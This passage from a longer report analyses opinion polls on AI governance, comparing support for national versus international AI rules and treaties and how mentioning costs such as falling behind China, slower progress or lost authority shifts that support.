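Fewer Americans may also want the US to lead in AI than the RAND ratings suggest. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of Americans called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22% gave it little or no importance, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. Much of the difference could come from the surveys' different scales, since RAND's 72% includes people who answered 6 out of 10.

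### Developing AI with friends

For Gallup, Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on how Americans want their country to develop AI:

- 42% favoured a partnership with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries.
- 19% preferred to work with a smaller group of the closest allies.
- 14% wanted the United States to work independently.

Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

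This is cooperation to advance AI, and it is compatible with racing against China. Someone could support a group of democracies developing AI together and still oppose any treaty that would slow AI development. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Asked who should make the rules for AI companies, 54% of respondents chose the US government and 53% chose companies working together. Respondents could evidently select more than one answer, but none of the reported options was an international body. The result therefore shows support for government rules but doesn't show that people prefer national rules to international ones.

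### Yes or no to a treaty

The clearest support for binding international rules comes from the University of Maryland's deliberative surveys, in which people read a briefing and arguments on both sides before giving their recommendation. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put a detailed treaty to 3,610 registered American voters in February 2024. It had two parts:

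1. Member countries would set rules for large-scale AI programs, to make sure that human operators could always shut them down, that they were secure against hacking and misuse, and that they did not have serious unintended effects.
2. An international agency would monitor and inspect these programs. Members would have to disclose information and accept inspections, and would put pressure on other countries to do the same.

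The briefing told respondents that some experts feared AI could escape human control and that others thought such fears unrealistic. Afterward, 77% of respondents, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans, said the United States "should actively work with other nations to create such an international treaty".

Support has held up since then. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), 77% of 2,509 American adults surveyed in February 2026 again favoured a treaty on large-scale AI. Republican support was 78%, higher than in 2024. In the programme's May and June surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, support ranged from 70% to 84%. The samples came from online panels of volunteers.

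These answers show that most Americans would approve of a treaty once they had heard the case for and against it, but not that they would prefer a treaty to national rules. In 2024, Kull and colleagues also asked about a new federal agency for AI, and 74% were in favour. At least 51% must have supported both, since that 74% and the 77% who supported a treaty add up to 151%. In 2026, when support for the agency reached 80%, at least 57% supported both.

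Most respondents in 2024 supported each of the survey's nine proposals, which ranged from testing AI programs to labelling fake videos. Support ranged from 72% to 86%, with the treaty on large-scale AI near the middle. Americans were about as willing to regulate AI through a treaty as through domestic rules, but there is no sign that they found the treaty especially attractive.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision. One argument against it was that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage over those that kept their word. Some 60% found this argument convincing, but 74% still supported the treaty. The argument also included claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and protect soldiers, so some of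 the 60% may have found those claims convincing instead.

Support for the weapons treaty was 81% in 2024 and 79% in early 2026, so the 2025 figure looks more like a dip than the start of a decline. Part of the 2025 drop may have come from a change in who took part, because the 2024 survey included only registered voters.

### Why the answers differ

| Survey | What people were choosing | What "international" meant | Rival or cost | Main answer |
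|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lundgren and Tallberg** | National or international rules | Rules that many countries agree on | None mentioned | International by 2.9 points; no clear preference in the US |
| **Sargent and colleagues** | Who should run advanced AI | An unspecified multinational partnership | Earlier questions about China | Most who named an overseer chose a partnership |
| **Vigers and Lall** | How the US should develop AI | Working with friendly countries | Separate question about staying ahead | 61% with allies, 14% alone |
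| **Kull and colleagues** | Yes or no to an AI treaty | Shared rules, an agency and inspections | None in the proposal | 77% in favour |

The biggest difference between the studies is whether people had to choose between national and international rules. A Maryland survey found overwhelming support for a treaty, while a conjoint experiment found no preference between the two levels. Both results would be expected if most Americans welcomed both a strong national law and a treaty, because they would say yes when asked about a treaty but might pick either when made to choose.

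The word "international" also covers different arrangements. An American who hears that many countries will agree on rules may think of Europe or of China. The coalition of friendly countries in Gallup's survey excludes China, while the treaty in the Maryland survey would pressure China to accept inspections. None of these surveys asked directly about a deal between the United States and China, the agreement that matters most for frontier AI. Experiments that vary a treaty's members and terms come closer to measuring support for such a deal.

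Mentioning a rival country in a survey may change what respondents have in mind. RAND's respondents rated the danger of Chinese leadership before choosing who should oversee AI, and they still chose multinational and public-private partnerships more often than the other named options. But those most worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Mentioning China may therefore divide respondents more, even if the overall result barely changes.

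Most of these questions did not mention any downside for the respondent's own country. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most American voters still preferred stricter regulation when pollsters said it might make their country lose its lead. However, that question was about regulation in general, not a choice between national and international rules.

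Finally, people may want one organisation to write the rules and another to build or run the technology. A multinational partnership that operates advanced AI would resemble the joint laboratory in the MAGIC proposal more than a treaty with inspectors. Someone might trust such a laboratory but want Congress to regulate it, while someone else might want global safety rules but leave development to American companies. Both views are consistent, but a pollster could count either as support for national or international control, depending on the question.

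### Where people do prefer national control

The claim that people prefer national control seems true of China, based on one survey. Some of the national proposals in the experiment had firms writing the rules, which is not government control, but the most popular combination among Chinese respondents was national rules written by the government. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that they would choose such rules about 58% of the time if the purpose was safety, compared with 54% for the international version. Nearly half of the Chinese sample had a university degree or expected to get one, a far higher share than in China as a whole, so less educated people may think differently.

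In the United States, estimated support for government safety rules on AI is about 60% whether the rules are national or international, so Americans in general don't prefer one level over the other. A preference for national control better describes the Americans most worried about China, who lean towards the US government or American companies when they choose an overseer.

In the other five countries, the claim is wrong because people on average prefer international rules. But that preference is weak, and the content of a proposal can easily outweigh it. Across all seven countries, estimated support is about 56% for national government rules for safety, compared with 47% for international government rules that promote innovation. A government that wanted to keep control at home could therefore win over many people who prefer international rules by offering strong protection from AI.

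## What happens to support when an agreement would cost one's own country?

Support for restraining AI depends heavily on which drawback pollsters mention. At least eight in ten Americans still want safety rules when told that the rules would slow AI down, but when pollsters say that China might take the lead, some polls find a majority for restraint and others an even split. In a 2024 survey that asked the same question before and after mentioning China, support for limits on AI fell from 66% to 50%.

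Nearly all these questions are about rules that the United States would adopt by itself. America would not necessarily lose its lead in a joint slowdown, so the polls may understate how many people would accept one. But voters who expect China to cheat may see little difference between a joint slowdown and a unilateral one.

### Three kinds of cost

Pollsters often run together three things that a country could lose:

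- **Progress:** new medicines and products arrive later, whoever invents them.
- **A lead:** a rival catches up or overtakes, even if both countries' AI keeps improving.
- **Authority:** the government can no longer change its own rules at will, or has to admit foreign inspectors.

A policy can involve one of these losses without the others. Under a worldwide freeze, Americans would give up progress but keep their lead. A unilateral pause would put the lead at risk, but the US government would keep its authority because it could lift the pause at any time. A treaty that let development continue under foreign inspection would mainly reduce that authority. Someone who hears only that the country might "fall behind" has to guess which kind of policy the pollster means.

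The best way to measure how a cost affects support is to split a sample at random. A pollster could ask half the respondents whether their country should join an agreement to limit frontier AI, and ask the other half the same question with the words "even if this helps China catch up" added. Any difference beyond chance must come from the added words. With 1,000 people in each half, a five-point gap would be enough to rule out chance by the usual standard.

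Asking the same people before and after mentioning a cost is less reliable, because they remember their first answer and may guess what the pollster hopes to hear. Comparing separate polls cannot show that mentioning a cost changed support, because the date, sample and other wording also differ.

### A nationalist message in 2018

In a 2018 experiment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford University, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly varied the arguments people read, but not the cost of an agreement. YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000, according to GovAI (2019).

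All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing else. A second also read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked official memo that likened China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The last two groups read a warning that the race could cause catastrophic accidents. The warning ended with a quotation from Elon Musk for one group and from Stephen Hawking for the other.

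All respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China on avoiding those dangers, for example through joint research and common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The second was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The table gives the results in percentages, from GovAI's *Appendix B*. The remaining respondents chose the middle answer or did not know.

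| Extra article | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49 | 16 | 49 | 14 |
| **Stay ahead of China** | 46 | 19 | 48 | 17 |
| **Dangers, with Musk** | 50 | 16 | 46 | 20 |
| **Dangers, with Hawking** | 51 | 15 | 50 | 13 |

The nationalist article lowered support for cooperation by about three points. With around 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The article also did not raise support for military investment. The one clear effect Zhang and Dafoe identified in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* was that the warning with Musk's words reduced support for military investment. Hawking's version described the dangers in the same words but had no such effect, so the Musk result is a weak guide to what a warning about AI would do today.

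The experiment shows that about half of Americans would accept cooperation with China under an agreement with a clause about giving up advantages, three times as many as opposed it. It can't show how much that clause reduced support, because every group saw it.

Support here looks far lower than the 77% who favoured an AI treaty in the University of Maryland's later surveys, but much of that gap could come from differences in the answer options. About 36% of the group that read no extra article took neither side on cooperation, and roughly three-quarters of those who took a side agreed. The Maryland questions also included no downside for the respondents' own country.

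People's support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to their support for more military AI, even though the two policies seem opposed. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Many people apparently did not see the policies as a choice between one and the other, which is a reason to doubt that they had weighed the downside mentioned in the question.

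The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT appeared, when few Americans had reason to think about an AI race.

### Before and after a mention of China

The 16-point fall in support for limits comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, questioned 2,000 registered voters online for the project in May 2024. These were the questions, in the order in which the project reports them:

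1. Voters chose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development.
2. They read that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. They then said which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China's leadership worried 43% more, and rapid development at home worried 36% more.
3. They said how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI. Some 74% had no trust in it.
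4. They answered the first question again.

The table shows how the answers moved, in percentages.

| Voters | Fastest development, before | Fastest development, after | Limits, before | Limits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 19 | 33 | 66 | 50 |
| **Republicans** | 19 | 35 | 66 | 50 |
| **Democrats** | 24 | 36 | 64 | 50 |
| **Independents** | 14 | 26 | 67 | 51 |
| **Generation Z** | 34 | 35 | 55 | 53 |
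| **Baby boomers and older** | 14 | 30 | 73 | 52 |

The lead for limits over speed shrank from 47 points to 17, but limits stayed ahead in every group in the table. The project describes the 14-point rise in support for speed as 14% of Americans changing their minds. That is a net figure, so more people could have switched to speed if some moved the other way.

The prospect of losing a lead may explain only part of the shift. The question about trust also raised the possibility that China would promise to slow down and then cheat, which gave voters a separate reason to drop limits. Some people may also have changed their answer only because being asked twice suggested that their first answer was wrong. To measure that effect, the pollsters would have needed a comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

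In its summary of the results, America's New Majority Project advises readers on how to use the data, saying that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, though it acknowledges that rapid development remains a minority position. An organisation looking for an argument against restrictions has reason to choose questions that produce a large shift. The 16-point shift is therefore closer to what a campaign against limits might achieve than to the effect of a neutral reminder.

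Age made much more difference than party. Support for limits fell by 21 points among baby boomers and older voters, but by only two points among Generation Z. Younger voters had also been less worried about China leading in AI, which 23% of them called the greater risk, compared with 49% of the oldest group. The sample included only about 300 people under 30, so the figures for them are rough. But Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found a similar divide. In that survey, 56% of people aged 65 or over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

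### When the price is slower progress

Vigers and Lall report that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules and 11% were unsure. Gallup ran this 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The result does little to support that goal, so there is less reason to suspect slanted wording.

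Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even stronger support that September, with 86% of Americans in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed.

These questions may not have tested whether people would make a sacrifice. In the AP-NORC poll from the same month, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and for them a rule that slows it down has an added benefit. Only the 8% who said AI was developing too slowly, and some of those content with the current pace, would clearly be giving something up.

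Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, without saying which. Someone who likes safety rules in general might object to a particular one, such as a ban on training larger models. The words "more slowly" could describe either a five-year halt or a month of testing before each release, though the halt would delay progress far more.

How much people want to slow AI development depends on the options they are given. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. About 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

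Support for stopping looked higher in a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough to pause its development. Others said companies should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who would be content with a slowdown may well choose a pause if the main alternative is to carry on, so the same public could produce both this 48% and the 30% in the other poll.

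Neither Gallup's question about safety rules nor Quinnipiac's mentioned another country. Respondents may have thought of China anyway, since 85% of Gallup's respondents agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. But they could support the rules without accepting that China would gain from them.

### When the price is falling behind China

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), a short summary of a Politico poll, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. People can evidently believe in an extreme danger and still hesitate to give up a national advantage to avoid it. Some may also think that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself, or that China would build the same systems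 anyway.

Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for progressive clients, found more support for restraint. In an April 2026 survey that Swartz describes, it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting America's lead over China, and a majority chose the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters chose careful development over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China.

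The polls differ in what they asked people to give up and in how China came into the question.

| Poll | The cautious option | How falling behind came in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2025 | Careful development | As a reason to choose speed | About 8 in 10 cautious |
| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules | As a possible result of the rules | Majority for rules |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Limits on development | In earlier questions | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |
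| Goddard, 2026 | Slowing down | As a possible result of slowing | Split |

Support for caution was highest in the Fox News poll, which mentioned China only as a reason to hurry. Respondents could choose careful development and still expect America to stay ahead. That was harder with the Politico question, which presented the possible loss as a result of slowing down. The Politico question was also about a slowdown itself, which is a bigger demand than strict rules on testing or data security, since a company can obey those without slowing down much. Both differences would lower support, but four polls with different samples and dates can't show how much either one mattered.

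Polls can also overstate support for restraint by comparing it with a weak alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, shared an earlier poll with TIME in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China "unconstrained by domestic regulations". Many people who want to race would also want some rules, so opposition to an unregulated race does not show how much of a lead voters would give up.

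In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters and found that a majority wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz concludes that voters value both America's lead and safety but mostly choose safety when they have to pick one.

An agreement that bound both countries could satisfy voters who want strict rules and also want to slow China down. None of the four questions in the table offered that option. The distrust in the 2024 survey suggests that many voters would doubt that such an agreement would be kept, but it doesn't show how they would answer if inspectors could check compliance.

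### Who do Americans think is ahead?

People who warn about losing the lead assume that America has one, but in Pew's June 2026 survey, only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI. Another 36% said China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

This impression dates back to at least 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. About 46% of the first group rated America's as above average or the best in the world, while 53% of the second group rated China's that highly. Zhang and Dafoe thought Americans were underestimating their own country and warned that exaggerated accounts of China's abilities could add to tensions.

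Americans still seem to underestimate their country's lead in AI. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model slightly ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Someone who believes that China already leads may take "we could fall behind" to describe the present. That could make a slowdown seem less risky, because there is no lead to lose, or more alarming, because America would have further to catch up. A pollster could test which effect is stronger by telling a random half of respondents which country is ahead before asking whether they would accept a slowdown.

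### Concern without a choice

Many widely reported figures on the AI race, like Pew's on American leadership, come from asking people to rate a single goal, so they do not show what people would sacrifice for it. Sponsors can also pick whichever goal suits them. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, potentially threatening America's long-term security. It is very unlikely that all of them thought the country was losing, because in the Gallup survey earlier that year only 22% said the United States was falling behind in AI, while 34% said it was keeping pace and 12% said it was moving ahead. TechNet's question mentioned both a faster rival and a threat to security, and respondents could express concern about either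 without giving anything up.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include actors, musicians and writers, has the opposite interest, because AI threatens many of their jobs. In March, Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a poll commissioned by the campaign found guardrails on AI more popular than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Both sponsors' results can be accurate, since most voters may worry about foreign competitors and also want guardrails. Neither poll's headline finding shows which they would choose if they had to.

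The same caution applies to ratings from pollsters with no commercial interest. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They also thought that protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation. That second result does involve a choice, but voters can put innovation in general second without picturing a Chinese victory.

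### Democrats and Republicans

Americans of both parties worry about AI, but Republicans attach more importance to the international AI race. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and technological innovation (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). They disagreed more about how much priority to give to competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm.

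The party figures below are percentages. Landymore compares people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump, and the other rows compare Democrats with Republicans.

| Opinion | Source | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 88 | 79 |
| AI is advanced enough to pause its development | Landymore | 58 | 44 |
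| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76 | 54 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center | 34 | 54 |

The parties are closest on keeping rules even if development slows. They differ more on the pause, where Harris voters preferred stopping to continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly even, at 44% to 40%. Trump voters were this divided without any mention of a rival, so a stated risk of falling behind could easily tip them against a pause. Goddard's summary is consistent with this, as it singles out Trump's voters as especially keen to keep a lead over other countries.

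Beliefs about AI's danger explain little of this partisan gap. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. That 10-point gap is half the 20-point gap in Pew's question about leadership. Many Trump voters seem to accept that AI is dangerous but care more about who builds it first.

Mentioning China can also lower Democrats' support for limits. In the 2024 before-and-after survey, support fell by 14 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, a negligible difference. Democrats' support fell even though slightly more of them saw rapid American development as the greater risk (41%) than Chinese leadership (37%). Among Republicans, 47% saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk and 35% rapid American development.

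In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities in every party supported stricter rules on AI even if they made American companies less competitive. In a survey a year later, when the stated consequence was losing the lead over China, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but they were more opposed than Democrats or independents. Naming China may not explain the weaker Republican support, because the surveys took place a year apart and AI had changed a great deal in between.

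AI still divides Americans much less than most political subjects do. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls this striking and says the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans. Voters who do not yet associate AI with a party may follow their leaders once the parties take clearer sides. Ortutay and Sanders note that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so his opposition to a slowdown would not persuade everyone.

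### When the price is authority

Pollsters have asked much less about the national control a country would give up under an international agreement. Domestic safety rules take no power away from the government that wrote them, but a treaty might oblige it to admit inspectors or to keep a rule that a later president wanted to repeal.

In TechNet's November 2025 poll, 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. The alternative was separate rules in different American states, an arrangement that technology companies dislike. Voters who prefer federal rules to state rules may or may not want the United States to sign a treaty, so this result is not evidence about support for international agreements.

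The University of Maryland surveys come closer because their AI treaty included inspections. But they presented inspections to respondents as a feature of the proposal, not as a loss of American control. Their argument about countries cheating on a weapons treaty also concerned losing an advantage rather than authority.

Support might be lower if a survey question named the power a government would lose. "Allow international inspectors to visit American data centres" and "give up America's right to decide who enters its data centres" could describe the same clause. A fair test would show each version to a random half of the sample.

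### Outside the United States

Almost all the polls that state a cost come from America. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment offers some indirect evidence about other publics, because people had to choose between safety and innovation as the aim of AI rules, which resembles choosing between safety and faster progress. British, German and American respondents clearly favoured safety, as the American polls suggest they would. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

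Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth from technology because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. If so, people there could seriously object to an agreement that slows progress, even though slower progress hardly troubles Americans. But Lundgren and Tallberg proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and no one in the experiment was told that safety rules would reduce growth.

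The same survey asked about trading sovereignty for cooperation on global problems in general. The answers indicate people's attitudes toward that trade, but they don't measure how support for an AI agreement would change if it required their own country to give up some authority.

The fear of losing a lead is the hardest to study abroad, because most countries have no lead in frontier AI to lose. A slowdown might even help a Brazilian or South African company catch up. Lundgren and Tallberg note that in trade and environmental politics, too, people's preferences tend to reflect their country's competitive position. On that view, a question about falling behind would matter most in the United States and China. But in China the question would have to be about falling behind America, and we can't predict from the American results how people there would answer.

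## Why would people rather keep control at home?

In the seven-country experiment, only the Chinese public preferred national AI rules on average. Many people in the other six countries also lean toward national rules, including the Americans most worried about China. They may trust their own government more than any other, put their compatriots first, expect foreign governments to cheat, want rule-makers they can vote out, or take their view from leaders who describe AI as a race.

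Pollsters have measured trust with questions specifically about AI. But most of the experimental evidence on favouring compatriots and on cheating comes from trade and climate policy, so it is a weaker guide to AI.

### Trust in one's own government

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival country least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li had predicted this in a 2025 talk, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, arguing that people trust their own country most and that the gap in trust is widest for countries they see as hostile.

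This fits the Chinese preference for national rules. It fits Americans less well, since they show no such preference on average, perhaps because Li asked about leading global AI governance. An American who trusts Washington most in that role may want it to negotiate an agreement rather than avoid one.

An institution can also rank first without being highly trusted, and a different question can change the order. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans about who should develop and manage AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). The federal government ranked below most technology companies and close to the United Nations.

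The broadest evidence comes from a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, not including China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. The table shows the percentage with some or a lot of trust. The median is the middle country's figure.

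| Respondents | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median of 25 countries** | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| **India** | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| **Germany** | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| **United Kingdom** | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| **United States** | 44 | 43 | – | 13 |
| **Greece** | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| **Nigeria** | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |

People trusted their own country more than any of the outsiders in 13 of the 25 countries, though in five of those the lead was only one or two points. In nine countries, at least one outsider scored higher. So trust in one's own government is common, but many people trust an outsider about as much.

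The EU is the only international body in the survey, and it already has binding AI rules. Across the nine member countries Pew surveyed, a median of 54% trusted the EU and 55% trusted their own country. Poland was the only one where the national figure was more than a point higher. People can evidently trust a shared regulator as much as a national one, at least when their country belongs to it.

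Distrust of a rival is much stronger. About 76% of Americans had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, and only 7% of Japanese trusted it. This distrust is a serious obstacle to an agreement that relies on China's word, but less of one to international rules in general, which need not put China in charge.

People also say they trust AI products from home. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones narrowly behind, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. People in most of the countries thought China was ahead in AI, but Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More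 than three-quarters of respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country.

The poll measured trust in products, and someone who wants a locally made chatbot may also be happy with international safety rules. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up, and most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

### When people trust outsiders more

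If people want national control because they trust their own government, then people who distrust it might want outside rules. Greece, Nigeria and Kenya seem like places where this could be true. In Kenya, 54% trusted their own country to regulate AI, while 62% trusted the United States and 61% trusted China.

The Greek and Nigerian answers probably have different causes. Nigerians were willing to trust almost everyone, though they trusted their own country least. Greeks trusted nobody much. They trusted the EU most, but 58% distrusted it too, so many might see a European or international regulator as only the less bad choice.

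Pew's word "effectively" may also matter, because it covers a regulator's power as well as its honesty. A Nigerian could think well of officials in Abuja and still doubt that they could make a Californian company change its model. Someone who wants outside rules for that reason wants them to help the national government rather than replace it.

A rough check is to compare Pew's figures with the results of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in the six countries that appear in both.

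| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | International over national rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **India** | 89 | +5.4 |
| **Germany** | 70 | +4.2 |
| **South Africa** | 64 | +7.0 |
| **United Kingdom** | 57 | +3.4 |
| **United States** | 44 | +0.4 (unclear) |
| **Brazil** | 36 | +4.6 |

Distrust at home doesn't appear to push people towards international rules, since the preference for those rules doesn't grow as trust falls. Indians trust their own country most and have the second-strongest preference for international rules, perhaps because they expect their government to negotiate well. Americans are fairly distrustful and have no clear preference.

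Six countries are too few to rule out a connection, and national averages can hide differences between individuals. Brazilians who distrust their government may be keener on international rules than those who trust it. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also did not include Greece, Nigeria or Kenya, where the effect might be strongest.

Distrust of one's own government can be part of a wider doubt that anyone will control AI. Among Greeks who were more excited than concerned about AI, 51% trusted Greece to regulate it and 62% trusted the EU. Among those who were more concerned than excited, 16% trusted Greece and 30% trusted the EU, so most trusted neither. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. The people with the most reason to want strict rules may therefore be the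 hardest to convince that any particular body can enforce them.

### Putting compatriots first

People may also want national control because they care more about their compatriots than about foreigners, or because they want their country to stay ahead. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) uses a trade experiment to show that these are different motives.

In December 2013, 2,350 American adults from a randomly recruited panel each read about a possible trade policy. Mutz and Kim randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

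- The United States gains jobs and its trading partner loses jobs.
- The United States loses jobs and its trading partner gains jobs.
- Both countries gain jobs.

The number of jobs also varied. Respondents then rated the policy on a four-point scale.

Respondents strongly favoured Americans. Only 22% supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad, while more supported a policy that would create one American job and eliminate 1,000 abroad. Even respondents who rejected the idea that America is superior to other countries put American jobs first.

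But on average, respondents did not mind the other country gaining too. As long as America gained jobs, support was almost the same whether the other country gained or lost (averages of 2.78 and 2.74). If people think about AI in the same way, an agreement that made Americans safer would not lose support just because it also made Chinese people safer.

Two groups did care about coming out ahead. People who like some groups to dominate others preferred the policy when the trading partner lost jobs, and so did people who had said months earlier that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of another's. About half of the sample thought trade helped other countries' workers and hurt American workers. Some respondents may also have welcomed a foreign loss while others disliked causing one, and these reactions could offset each other in the overall average.

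Mutz and Kim asked respondents what had gone through their minds. In the group that read about American losses and foreign gains, 53% wrote something that favoured Americans or disparaged foreigners, compared with 23% in the group that read about gains for both countries.

AI could provoke more rivalry than trade does, because a rival with better AI might be a military danger, while a trading partner with more factory jobs seldom is. That danger is why relative gains matter so much between states. Sargent and colleagues found a link between worry about China and support for American overseers, which is consistent with this explanation but is only a correlation.

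In the same survey, people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from AI. If so, better information about AI would do little to reduce the worry, but better relations with China might.

People can care most about their compatriots without favouring national control. An American who thinks an AI accident in China could kill Americans has a patriotic reason to want inspectors in Chinese data centres. A deal to allow inspections would also protect China, but the same person would reject it for that reason only if they cared more about staying ahead than about being safe.

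### Fear that others will cheat

Most American voters do not trust China to keep an AI agreement, but the University of Maryland's survey on autonomous weapons suggests that people can worry about cheating and still support a treaty.

Climate policy offers more evidence on how people respond when other countries don't do their share. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed surveys from 26 countries. One of these surveys, from 2009, asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their country should do as much as possible against climate change even if other countries did less, or only as much as other countries did. On average, 79% chose as much as possible. In the United States, 76% did.

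Another survey covered 16 countries, most of them developing ones, before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. It asked separately what respondents' own country should do if others reached an agreement and if they did not. These were the average answers:

| Should one's own country act? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Yes, whatever others do** | 86% |
| **Only if others act** | 8% |
| **Only if others do not act** | 3% |
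| **No, whatever others do** | 4% |

In China, 96% wanted to act in either case. Among Americans, 73% did, and 12% wanted to act only if others did.

Tingley and Tomz found considerable support for economic sanctions on countries that pollute and for shaming them in international meetings, especially if they were breaking a treaty. Many people apparently wanted to punish countries that cheated without giving up on reducing pollution themselves.

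A carbon tax is a more concrete test of support than a poll question about whether one's country should do as much as possible, because the tax would raise people's own bills. *Improving Public Support for Climate Action Through Multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2021) surveyed 6,000 adults in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about such a tax. Support was 53% if their country acted alone and 60% if other major economies did the same. The difference is evidence that some people's support depends on what other countries do, but most supporters seem to have been willing for their country to act alone.

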